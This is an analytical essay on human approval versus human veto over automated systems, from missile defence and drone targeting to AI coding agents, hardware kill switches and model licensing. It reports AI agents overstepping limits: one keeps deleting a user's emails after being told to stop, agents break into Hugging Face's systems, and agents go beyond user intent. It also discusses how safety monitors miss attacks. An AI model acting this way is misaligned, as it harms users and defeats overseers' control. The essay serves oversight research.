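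The House committee's version mostly told the Pentagon to update its directive and left the details to officials. On 15 October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) was still comparing a House bill with a Senate committee draft. A later text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), dated 8 December, includes a section on standards for networked, autonomous weapons that defend against small drones. The bill had not yet passed on that date, so the Senate committee's rules were still proposals.

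The Pentagon has begun to build an organisation for using these weapons. In June the Senate committee proposed a Robotic and Autonomous Systems Command, which would be the first new combatant command since 2019, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Lawmakers Eye Four-Star Command for Unmanned, Autonomous Systems*. On 30 September Hegseth announced a similar body, the Autonomous Warfare Command. Officials plan to nominate its commander by 7 January 2027 and to have it partly working by 1 October, according to Vincent (2026) in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. A new combatant command needs legislation, but the memo says the secretary can delegate existing powers if Congress does not act. According to the memo, the command is meant to build and sustain large numbers of affordable unmanned weapons. Large numbers make individual approval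 harder, as the example of a hundred drones shows.

### Should a person approve every engagement?

The loss of Nathan White's aircraft is the strongest evidence for requiring approval. If Patriot had needed a separate command to fire, bringing the launchers to "ready" would not have launched a missile. Requiring approval also identifies a person who decided to use force, and it gives people a chance to use information that the computer lacks. Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the 2023 revision of the directive, told NOTUS that it would be useful for Congress to write the human role in decisions about force into law. He was less worried about changes to the directive itself, because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons.

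The 37 deaths on the Stark are one argument against requiring human approval for every shot. A ship that must wait for approval cannot reliably stop a missile that leaves 17 seconds to respond. Approval also failed to prevent the destruction of the Tornado and two airliners, and it would do little against errors in information that both the computer and the person rely on. Early in the 2026 war with Iran, US forces mistakenly struck a girls' school that their records listed as a military site, reportedly because the data were out of date.

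The threshold from the comparison of defaults helps separate these cases. Suppose a missile that gets through kills 37 people, as on the Stark, and a mistaken shot kills the two crew of a friendly jet. Counting only deaths, firing by default is better if the chance that the target is a missile exceeds 2/(2 + 37), or about 5%. If the mistaken shot would instead kill 290 people on an airliner, the chance must exceed 290/(290 + 37), or about 89%. A crew near a civil air route should therefore be much more reluctant to choose automatic fire than one in empty ocean. Restricting automatic fire to low, fast objects can keep it from targeting airliners.

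The case for automatic fire is weaker for weapons used to attack, because the attacker usually chooses when to strike and can wait for approval. The main difficulty is jamming, which can cut the link to the operator. Just Security describes two ways to attack despite jamming. In Ukraine's strike on Russian airfields in June 2025, operators selected the final targets, and the drones could then finish the attack without a radio signal. Russia's V2U drone can select its own targets when jamming blocks the link, according to Ukrainian intelligence.

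The first method still requires a person's approval, but gets it before the link fails. That works for a parked bomber, which will still be there a few minutes later. Approval to attack a moving vehicle soon goes out of date, and the weapon must then either give up the attack or choose a target by itself. If it gives up, the attacker usually loses one drone and an opportunity, while a wrong choice can kill civilians. The case for requiring approval is therefore much stronger here than on a ship that has 17 seconds left to respond to an incoming missile.

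## How well people approve and how well they supervise

Approving and supervising make different demands on people, although the formula for choosing between a gate and a veto assumed that they judge equally well in both roles. A person in the loop judges one request after another, most of which deserve approval. A person on the loop may watch for hours while nothing needs correcting, then have to understand a fault and take over within minutes or seconds. Approvers tend to fail by approving requests without checking them, while supervisors tend to fail by missing the problem or being unready to handle it.

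### The ironies of automation

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, used examples from process plants and aircraft to explain why supervising is hard. Engineers often automate a task because they consider people unreliable. They then leave people the parts they could not automate, along with the job of noticing when the automation fails. That job can be harder than the one the machine took over.

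Part of the difficulty is sustaining attention. Bainbridge cites experiments on *vigilance*, the ability to keep watching for something rare, in which even highly motivated people could not watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour if little happened on it. An alarm can replace continuous watching, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken. Making operators keep a log does not help much, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

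The half-hour is not a fixed limit. In *Vigilance and Automation* (Wohleber et al., 2019), 131 people ran a quiet two-hour surveillance mission with several simulated drones. Their accuracy fell over time on the more demanding task, especially when the automation was unreliable.

Skills also fade without practice. An operator who used to control a plant by hand and now only watches it may have become a beginner again, yet has to take over just when the plant is behaving strangely. A 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* found signs of this among doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI for some colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without AI, the doctors found precancerous growths 28.4% of the time before the introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so other changes at the centres may have contributed.

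A person taking over also needs to know what the machine has been doing. Bainbridge reports that manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. A supervisor who has to act at once has very little information. The time needed to understand the problem, which is part of the formula for a veto window, is therefore longest for someone who has only been watching.

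Bainbridge's last objection applies to approvers as much as to supervisors. A computer can weigh more factors than a person can, and do it faster, so nobody can check in real time that it is following its rules correctly. People can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. If a company installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough, it has given the person who checks it "an impossible task".

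Even an alert supervisor may not know when to step in. In *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, Dekker and Woods asked air traffic controllers, pilots and dispatchers to work through a future system in which aircraft choose their own routes and controllers handle only the exceptions. Early on, a controller has little evidence to justify intervening, and waiting for more may leave too little time to act. Barshi writes that aviation still struggles to move people from "on the loop" to "in the loop" in time, and repeats a call for designers to ensure that powerful automation is at least not silent when it is wrong.

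### Consent and exception compared

*Automation management strategies* surveyed 206 airline pilots. Most strongly favoured management by consent, where the automation acts only if the pilot approves, mainly because it kept them in control. When they imagined high workload, little time or a less critical task, their preference shifted towards management by exception, where the automation acts unless the pilot overrides it.

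*Management by consent in human-machine systems* (Olson and Sarter, 2001) tested whether pilots who are asked for consent give it knowingly. Thirty Boeing 757 pilots each flew eight simulated descents while receiving instructions from air traffic control. Every descent contained a conflict that should have made the pilot refuse or intervene. *Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems* (Olson and Sarter, 1999) distinguished two kinds of conflict. In a *goal conflict*, the problem is in the instruction itself, such as an order to descend to an altitude above the aircraft. In an *implementation conflict*, the instruction is sound but the automation carries it out in a way the pilot doesn't expect.

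The pilots often missed the conflicts and let the automation proceed, especially when they were short of time. They did worst on implementation conflicts, and worst of all when the automation did more than they expected. They had trouble predicting what it would do, and its displays gave them too little information. Olson (1999), in *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems*, adds that pilots with high trust in air traffic control detected fewer conflicts, as did pilots with low trust in the automation. The experiment had no management-by-exception group, so it shows that requiring approval can fail, but not that a veto would have worked better.

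In 2002, Ruff, Narayanan and Draper compared manual control, management by consent (the system acts only if a person approves) and management by exception (it acts unless a person overrides). Twelve people used all three to supervise one, two or four simulated drones searching for targets. The computer's advice was always correct for some participants and 95% correct for the others, and the researchers did not tell them which they had. Performance was clearly better under management by consent than under either alternative, although participants' ratings of workload, awareness and trust also depended on the number of drones and the reliability of the advice.

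Reviewers disagree about whether a follow-up study by Ruff and others confirmed the result. *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell) reports that the follow-up found no difference between consent and exception, but *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* (Cummings, Bruni and colleagues, 2007) cites both studies as favouring consent.

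In an experiment at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), the veto design gave better results on most measures. Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan (2005), in *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies*, had 12 people each direct four simulated drones against a list of targets, in one calm half-hour session and one busy one. They assigned three people to each of four designs. In the most automated design, the computer armed and fired the weapons but gave the operator up to 30 seconds to veto each action. In the second most automated design, the computer predicted busy periods and suggested schedule changes, while the operator armed and fired the weapons.

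In the busy session, the design with suggestions scored lowest and the veto design scored significantly higher. Cummings and Mitchell treat the design with suggestions as management by consent, but its problem was that operators became so absorbed in asking for later deadlines that they neglected their drones, which had little to do with approving shots.

Commanders sometimes cancelled a target by message during the mission, and participants destroyed eight cancelled targets in total. Cummings and Mitchell see evidence of automation bias in the errors made with the veto design. The data hardly support this, because participants also did badly with the least automated design and the difference between the four designs was far from significant (p = 0.878). Workload had a clearer effect, since seven of the eight errors happened in the busy session.

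In a drone simulator, *Effect of Pilot and Air Traffic Control Experiences and Automation* also compared consent with exception and found no significant difference. Across these studies, consent did better in one and exception in another, though exception's advantage was mostly unrelated to approval. The samples were too small to detect anything but a large effect, and the studies do not establish that people judge better in either role. People did worse in both roles under time pressure and heavy workload.

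### Following the machine

Studies of automation bias have tested more people. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the best-known experiment in 1999, and Skitka describes it in *Automation*, a report to the US space agency NASA. Eighty students flew eight short simulated flights, keeping a marker on a moving target while they watched gauges and a map for 100 events that needed a response. Half the students had a computer aid that announced events and told them what to do. It failed to announce six events and gave wrong instructions on six others. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right.

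| Average result | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Missed, of the 6 events the aid failed to announce | 2.44 (41%) | 0.18 (3%) |
| Wrong instructions followed, of 6 | 3.92 (65%) | None given |
| Correct responses to the other 88 events | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The aid improved the total score but made people much worse at catching its mistakes. Students who had it got about 11 more ordinary events right and about six fewer of the twelve events where it failed. If errors on those twelve were more than about 1.8 times as serious as ordinary errors, the students would have been better off without the aid.

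Excessive faith in the aid does not explain the result, because students underestimated its accuracy. On average, they thought it was right about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%. Only one student with the aid followed none of the six wrong instructions, and 23% followed all six.

Acting on a wrong instruction resembles wrongly approving an action that needs a person's permission. Missing an unannounced event is a failure of the manual backup. The experiment did not test whether people would veto a system's action.

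Professional pilots made similar errors. Aviation Today's *Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights in which a warning system falsely reported an engine fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots that five other indicators would show a real fire, yet virtually all the pilots shut the engine down. Afterwards, they said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. *Automation Bias*, by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, reports that pilots were also likely to "remember" confirming signs that had not been there. An approver may therefore give a sincere but mistaken account of what they checked.

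In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested a military version of the problem on 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, and some received advice from a human analyst or an AI system. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew most. The difficulty of the task and claims that the adviser was well tested also affected participants' decisions. The study had a far larger sample than the drone experiments, but its participants were members of the public whose choices had no consequences, and it compared advisers rather than defaults.

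### Rubber-stamping

*Rubber-stamping* means approving a request without examining it closely enough to find a reason to refuse it. Someone who does this still counts as being in the loop. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, objects to the term "in the loop" because it sets "no qualitative threshold for human involvement in a decision".

Operators who begin by checking proposals can slip into rubber-stamping them. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues describe a 2006 study by Dunlap and others in which each operator had to accept or reject plans proposed by several simulated combat drones. The operators drifted into "automatically accepting the usually correct proposals", and the drones attacked more things that were not targets.

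A high approval rate does not prove that the approver has stopped checking requests. If the machine is right 98% of the time, a perfect approver grants 980 of 1,000 requests, only 20 fewer than someone who grants them all without looking.

Suppose a person responds in time to 90% of signals with either a gate or a veto, and when supervising with a veto stops 80% of the false signals they examine. Of 100 false signals, the supervisor stops 72. The machine acts on the other 28, including 10 that nobody examined.

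| Design and behaviour | Wrong actions per 100 false signals |
|---|---|
| Veto, supervisor stops 80% of the false signals examined | 28 |
| Gate, approver refuses 80% | 18 |
| Gate, approver refuses 69% | 28 |
| Gate, approver refuses 35%, as Skitka's students did | 59 |
| Gate, approver refuses none | 90 |

If the approver and the supervisor judge equally well, requiring approval prevents the ten wrong actions that nobody examined. This advantage disappears once the approver lets through 11 percentage points more of the false signals than the supervisor would. An approver who refuses nothing still prevents those ten actions, but only because the system cannot act while the approver is absent.

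The general rule follows from the earlier loss formula. Let *a* be the share of false signals that an approver lets through after responding, and *b* the share that a supervisor lets through. If both let every genuine signal through, the gate is better only while

*a* − *b* < [(1 − *r*)/*r*] × [1 − *pM*/((1 − *p*)*F*)].

The first bracket is 0.11 when *r* is 90% and 0.01 when *r* is 99%. The second is at most 1, and it shrinks as missed activations become more harmful. So when people nearly always respond, a very small decline in the quality of approvals cancels the benefit of a gate, even if false activations are far worse than missed ones.

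Lapses of vigilance have the opposite effect. If a bored supervisor examines only half the signals but still stops 80% of the false ones among them, the machine acts on 60 of every 100 false signals, about as many as with the approver who refuses 35%. Nobody can say in general which decline is worse, because the experiments have not measured both in the same task.

Approvers can miss a larger share of a machine's errors when the machine makes fewer of them. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searched cluttered images for tools. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in 100 did. If approvers behaved the same way, they would miss 35 errors from a machine that made 500 in 1,000 requests, and three from a machine that made ten. The more accurate machine would still cause less harm in total, but its approver would contribute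 less to safety.

### Three military cases

In April 2024, the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that the Israel Defense Forces had used an AI system called Lavender to identify suspected militants in Gaza. According to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, the report relied on six unnamed intelligence officers. They alleged that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people and was wrong about 10% of the time. They also alleged that officers spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly checking that the person was a man.

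The military acknowledged that Lavender exists but described it as "a database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources". It said that its systems assist human analysts without replacing them, and called the published figures "baseless in fact". The review times, error rate and number of targets are therefore in dispute.

If the officers' account is accurate, the required human approval was a rubber stamp. Checking a target's sex could not reveal that the system had mistaken a male civilian for a fighter. The checks may have been short because of the alleged number of targets. Reviewing 37,000 names would take about 206 working hours at 20 seconds each and more than 12,000 at 20 minutes each.

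US forces mistakenly struck a girls' school in Minab, Iran, killing more than 150 people, most of them children. Keating (2026) writes in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* that US forces hit about 1,000 targets that day, the first of the war, with the help of the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines intelligence and supports targeting. Bloomberg reported that Palantir later changed Maven to re-examine the underlying intelligence before making a recommendation.

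Maven's part in choosing the school has not been publicly established, nor has what its reviewers looked at. A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, but that rate is a poor guide to the time spent on each, because many teams can work at once and planners may have approved targets long before. If outdated records were the cause, more time would have helped only if a reviewer had used it to check another source, such as a recent photograph.

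In the third case, somebody found the mistake in time. CNN reported on 18 September 2026 that the US military had prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East during the war with Iran. According to an intelligence report, the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. CNN's sources called the report "entirely false" and said an analyst using AI had misidentified the cargo. Military aircraft were already in the air when the error was discovered, and one source thought the incident "almost started a war".

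Keating considers this a textbook example of automation bias. That is plausible but unproven, because CNN did not explain how the analyst had used AI or who discovered the error. Jacquelyn Schneider, a Stanford researcher and former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that bad analysts have always passed on reports without questioning their sources, and that AI makes it easier to be confident while seeing less of where the data came from. A commander deciding whether to board the ship could have stopped the boarding, but might have been unable to tell from the finished report that its central claim was false.

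### Remedies

Independent information doesn't help if people don't use it, as happened with Skitka's students, who had perfect gauges, and the pilots, who had five other signs of fire. A stronger method is to make people think before they see the machine's answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this in 2021 with 199 people who got advice from a simulated AI system on which ingredients to replace in a meal. Some had to choose before the advice appeared, some had to wait for it and others had to ask for it. These designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than showing the advice with an explanation did. People gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most, so an organisation that adopts them should expect complaints. A ship with 17 seconds to launch an interceptor also has no time for a forced delay.

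Seeded test cases are deliberate errors that an organisation mixes with real requests. Airports already insert images of weapons into X-ray scans of luggage. In a later experiment, Wolfe and colleagues found that short bursts of practice with many targets and full feedback helped people keep finding targets when they became rare again. Seeded cases also measure how often approvers miss errors, which an approval rate doesn't. If an approver catches 60 of 100 planted errors, the organisation can estimate that about 40% of real ones get through, provided the approver can't recognise the planted ones. Bainbridge warned against making the machine itself fail more often to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it.

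The drone experiments support limits on workload. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* estimates how many drones one person can handle, taking into account the time drones spend waiting for attention. Even with management by exception, delays caused by the operator losing track of events cut the estimate by 36%. In the MIT experiment, such delays made up 63% of waiting time in the calm session and 72% in the busy one. More automation reduced the time spent giving commands but did not reliably keep operators aware of what was happening. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues put the limit for a mission against air defences at about five drones.

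Adding a second person helps less than the calculations for two keys suggest. In a study published in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and colleagues found that two-person crews were as likely as individuals to miss unannounced events and to follow wrong instructions. This counts against relying on the "second pair of eyes" that The Cove's article proposes for AI-recommended strikes, at least if both people look at the same screen. The study also found that training people about automation bias reduced how often they followed wrong instructions, but not how often they missed events. Such training may help approvers more than people who have to notice what the machine has overlooked.

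Holding people accountable has had mixed results. Students made fewer errors when experimenters told them they would have to justify their performance. Mosier and colleagues found no significant effect when they imposed accountability on professional pilots. Pilots who already felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful to begin with.

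Bainbridge suggested keeping operators' skills from fading by letting them control the process by hand for a short time in each shift or, where that is impractical, practise on a simulator. Training cannot cover faults that nobody has foreseen, so it should teach general strategies as well as set responses. Where shutting down is simple and cheap, Bainbridge preferred to do it automatically so that operators don't have to take over suddenly.

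Refusing should also take no more work than approving. Beck and colleagues tested this in *Bias in the Loop* (2025) by having 2,784 people review an AI system's suggestions for labelling images. Those who had to correct each error they reported put in less effort and accepted more wrong suggestions. A guard who had to write a report after every cancelled discharge would have a similar reason to let the timer run out.

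## Approval and stop switches for AI systems

Designers and governments face the choice between approval and override for the individual actions of software agents, the chips that run AI models, and the release of new models. The choice comes up constantly with agents, because an agent that writes code or manages email takes many small actions, any of which could delete a file or send it to the wrong person.

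### Permission for each action

Claude Code, an agent from the AI company Anthropic, writes software and runs commands on its user's computer. By default, it used to ask for permission before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced a new default for most individual and team users from 14 August, in which a second AI model checks the agent's riskier actions and blocks those it judges dangerous. After a block, the agent tries another approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, it goes back to asking for permission.

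With automatic review, software instead of a person approves or blocks an AI agent's actions. The user is on the loop, able to interrupt, and decides on an action only when the agent asks about one that was blocked. Cursor is one coding tool that offers this. *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, by Gomes and McPeak, explains why: after enough prompts, "people stop reading carefully".

Anthropic found that users approved 97% of permission requests but rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented. The company also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, in which one permission request partway through a coding session showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while the automatic check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers refused only six commands that the check missed, so using both would have stopped 943. Testers refused about 17% of the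 dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

Anthropic sells the product, and the testers may have been less careful than usual because none of their own files were at stake. The automatic check also did worse on real mistakes, missing 17% of 52 cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. The company wrote that for someone who carefully approves every action, switching from manual approval to the automatic check is "arguably a regression", and it still recommends human review of high-stakes changes.

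People did much better in the experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). The 113 participants, none of them software professionals, supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions. Seven of those actions went beyond the task, such as buying an airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

| Design | Unrequested actions blocked | Requests per person |
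|---|---|---|
| The person approves every action | 59.6% | 18 |
| A model screens actions and refers some to the person | 53.9% | 10 |
| The person sets rules in advance | 39.6% | 10.9 |

In the third design, participants chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. In the second design, the screening model referred all seven unrequested actions to the person, who approved 46% of them, which limited the value of detecting them.

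Yan's participants may have caught more because bad actions were common and the prompts described them in plain language. Anthropic's experiment had one dangerous command in a long series of technical ones, much like the rare tools in Wolfe's image searches. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), which examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files, also found unclear prompts. Problems with human review contributed to 105 of the reported incidents. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt showed a command without its effect on the files. Some involved both.

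### Interruption and experience

According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new Claude Code users let the agent run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, rising to more than 40% after roughly 750 sessions. Over the same period, interruptions rise from about 5% of work steps to 9%. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from checking each step to stepping in when something goes wrong.

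Those interruptions may have little to do with danger. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval*, and 57% said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed. The most common reason, given by 65%, was that the agent had misunderstood the task. Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command. An interruption also stops only what the agent has not yet done, so it is poor protection against a deletion that takes a fraction of a second.

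Developers who gave agents more freedom also tended to approve more of the remaining requests without a close look. Overall, 64% of respondents often approved at least one of seven kinds of action this way, including 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code. Many respondents said that firm limits, visible actions or a way to reverse actions would persuade them to grant more freedom. Making actions reversible also strengthens the case for letting the agent proceed unless someone objects.

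For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference. A tool that turns ten quick approvals into a standing permission could therefore make permanent a choice the user made without paying attention.

### Does supervising agents make people worse at it?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that the problem goes beyond tiredness. Their argument has four steps:

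1. A person using an agent has to do their own work and also judge the agent's plans, tools and actions, which appear faster than anyone can review them.
2. The person therefore relies on shortcuts, such as assuming that the agent will follow its stated plan or that code is correct if it passes its tests.
3. Because the agent does the work, the person loses the skill and awareness needed to spot its mistakes, as Bainbridge predicted for plant operators.
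4. If developers train the agent on users' approvals, careless approvals reward confident summaries and simplified plans, which make the next version harder to check.

Mitchell and colleagues conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". The evidence is strongest for the first two steps. Anthropic's fall from 17% to 5% is consistent with them, but it happened within single sessions, and a night's sleep might reverse it. The third step requires a lasting loss of skill, and much of the evidence for that comes from other uses of AI, including a study of brain activity in people writing essays. The fourth is a plausible mechanism, but they do not test it.

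Mitchell and colleagues also answer three objections. The first is that people may adapt to agents as they did to search engines, but a search engine returns something to read, while an agent acts. The second is that better explanations may help, but explanations can mislead and do not cure fatigue. The third is that better-behaved agents may need less supervision, but nobody has demonstrated such reliability, and training on tired people's approvals could undermine it. The point about training has less force against a separate automatic check that developers do not train on those approvals.

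They suggest planting known errors, asking reviewers for their own view first, reviewing related changes as a batch, and requiring breaks. They also want each action approved by someone who does not benefit from it. They acknowledge that measuring reviewers' attention is a form of workplace surveillance.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) similarly argues that a system that asks a person hundreds of times can be less safe than one that asks five times. Anthropic's figures allow a rough calculation. If a filter refers 89% of dangerous commands to a fresh reviewer who refuses 17% of them, the reviewer stops about 15% of all dangerous commands. A reviewer who sees every request and has reached the fiftieth stops about 5%. Both results are poor, since blocking everything the filter flags would stop 89%.

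*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes work at Google DeepMind that anticipates attacks designed to wear reviewers down or show them harmless-looking summaries. It also describes an Amazon system that can hand control back to the user, who may accept, reject or change a proposed action.

### Stopping a running system

Yan recounts that a safety researcher told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent then began deleting messages from her inbox and did not stop when she told it to. No separate software enforced her instruction. A reliable approval gate or stop switch has to work even if the agent ignores instructions, just as a reactor's protection system works separately from its controller.

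One way to stop an AI agent is to block the credentials it needs. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes a product that does this, made by MuleSoft, part of the software company Salesforce. An operator can use it to halt one request, one agent or a whole company account. Large AI systems are harder to stop because they run on many computers, with "no single plug to pull".

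OpenAI changed its procedures after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An AI monitor now alerts staff when an agent appears to be doing something dangerous, and they must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. If nobody acts on the alert, however, the activity continues. OpenAI's stated goal is fully autonomous shutdown for severe problems, which would remove the need for someone to act in those cases and make the procedure more like the automatic trip of a nuclear reactor.

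Any such procedure depends on detection. Axios reports that Anthropic tested its monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, ten times each. The monitoring caught eight of the attacks every time and missed half of the 40 every time. OpenAI says its new monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the Hugging Face break-in, but it made that judgement already knowing the details of the case.

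### Chips that need a licence

A stop command is useless if it never arrives. For that reason, Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes chips that stop working unless they have recently received permission. An "off" signal cannot reliably reach stolen chips that someone has hidden, shielded and disconnected from the internet. Each chip would contain thousands of small security circuits, which work as follows:

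1. The circuit generates a random number that it uses only once and sends it to the licensing authority.
2. If the authority approves, it signs the number with a secret key and returns the result as a licence.
3. The circuit checks the signature and adds to its stored allowance.
4. Each operation uses part of the allowance. At zero, the circuit disables the part of the chip it controls.

An attacker would have to defeat most of the circuits without damaging the chip. The design is still a proposal. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), by the American think tank CNAS, found that existing chips already had many of the necessary parts, but estimated that making them secure enough would take 18 months to four years.

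*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls this kind of licensing a "pause button". The authority pauses the chips by withholding a license, so it can also pause them by accident if it fails to issue one.

| What goes wrong | Chips that need licences | System with a remote stop switch |
|---|---|---|
| The network or licence server fails | Halt when their allowance runs out | Keeps running, and a stop command may not reach it |
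| Nobody is on duty at the authority | Halt, unless software issues the licences | Keeps running |
| An attacker destroys all the keys | Halt permanently | Keeps running if the stop command needs those keys |
| An attacker steals the keys | Run for the attacker | The attacker can stop it |
| A government or company captures the authority | Run only for those it favours | Runs or stops as it chooses |

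To keep chips running through a network failure, Petrie proposes issuing licences that last for days and, if necessary, sending new ones by satellite or on a storage device. Longer licences also delay a shutdown. Chips that receive a new seven-day licence every day can run for at least six days after the licences stop arriving, whether the network has failed or the authority has decided to stop them. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) describes an earlier design that lets chips store several licences to avoid interruptions, which delays a shutdown in the same way.

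In Petrie's 2025 design, the allowance also returns to zero when a chip loses power. A data centre that lost its power and its connection could not restart until someone delivered new licences. The halt would waste time and money if the chips were training a model, and could endanger people if a hospital relied on them. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) mentions a milder default, in which an unlicensed chip keeps working at reduced capacity.

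A person's absence would stop the chips only if that person had to approve each licence renewal, which would be impossible at scale. One of Petrie's calculations assumes a million chips with a thousand circuits each, and two licences per circuit per day, which comes to two billion licences a day. People could decide which owners qualify, but software would have to issue the licences. Unless officials had to renew the list of owners regularly, chips would keep running until somebody removed their owner from it, so people would be on the loop even though each chip needs a licence to run.

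To protect against stolen keys, Petrie suggests using different keys for different batches of chips and requiring several independent parties to cooperate before anyone can use a key.

### Several signatures for a training run

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) discusses requiring several parties to approve large training runs, the long computations that produce new AI models. Chips would run a job only after every party had cryptographically signed it. The parties could include regulators, independent auditors or an international body. The paper calls the idea speculative and perhaps justified only in extreme scenarios.

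It cites permissive action links (PALs) as a precedent, describing them as locks that require several authorised people. A PAL needs only a code, so the two-person rule is the closer parallel, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) makes that comparison. The incentives also differ, because a government that locks its own nuclear weapons wants the lock to work, whereas a company that needs outsiders' signatures to use its own chips may look for a way round them.

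Choosing how many signatures to require involves the trade-off that Sah and Stiglitz studied. Suppose, for illustration, that each of five parties has a 95% chance of signing an acceptable run in time and a 10% chance of having its key stolen, and that these events are independent.

| Signatures required | Acceptable runs that start on time | Chance that a thief can start a run |
|---|---|---|
| All five | 77% | 0.001% |
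| Any three | 99.9% | 0.9% |

If all five must sign, anyone who captures one party can block every training run. If three are enough, someone must capture three parties to block a run or force one through. According to the 2024 paper, control by several parties makes it harder for one actor to impose risks on everyone, but it also gives each veto holder great power over a valuable technology.

The parties also need to understand what they are signing, but developers treat many details of a training run as trade secrets. The paper suggests cryptographic proofs that could establish certain facts about a run without revealing the rest. Without these or something similar, a signatory might know little more about what they are approving than Horowitz and Scharre's button-presser.

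### Licences and notice for new models

Governments can control the release of a finished model in two ways. Under a licensing system, the company must wait for approval, so an official who never answers keeps the model off the market. Under a notice system, the company informs the government, waits a set period and then releases the model unless officials block it. During this waiting period, or veto window, officials have to get access to the model, test it, decide and act.

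The case for a licence is stronger when a release is hard to reverse. A company cannot recall a model that people have downloaded. It can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but it cannot undo what users have already done with it.

The US system is hard to classify as either human-in-the-loop or human-on-the-loop. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework giving the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement. On paper, a company may proceed if officials say nothing. Yet on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI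 Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as a licensing system in practice.

These two cases show that the government has the power to stop or narrow a release. The Anthropic order was an override because the models were already available. The system becomes an approval requirement if companies will not release a model until officials signal that they have no objection. After the events of June, companies have good reason to wait, because a forced withdrawal may hurt them more than a delay. Whether the United States licenses models in practice therefore depends on both the wording of the order and what companies do when officials stay silent.

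### Two European duties

European Union law uses both kinds of control for automated decisions about people. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to certain decisions "based solely on automated processing", such as an automatic refusal of credit. Lawyers widely read this as requiring a person in the loop. Article 14 of the AI Act requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk AI systems during use. Overseers must be able to notice anomalies, guard against automation bias, and override or stop the system.

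Baum and Laux argue that Article 14 of the EU AI Act may protect people better than Article 22 of the GDPR, because a supervisor who can correct the system is worth more than a gatekeeper who never refuses. The test in Article 22, as worded, is whether a person took part in the decision, and someone who signs everything unread might meet it. Article 14 requires the overseer to be prepared and able to intervene effectively.

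This compares supervision at its best with approval at its worst. Courts and regulators have read Article 22 more strictly than its wording suggests. European data protection authorities say in their guidelines that token human involvement is not enough to avoid it. In the *SCHUFA* case, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision, so a lender that relies heavily on the score cannot avoid Article 22 just by having an employee sign the refusal. If an Article 14 overseer is absent or overloaded, the system's decision may take effect anyway.

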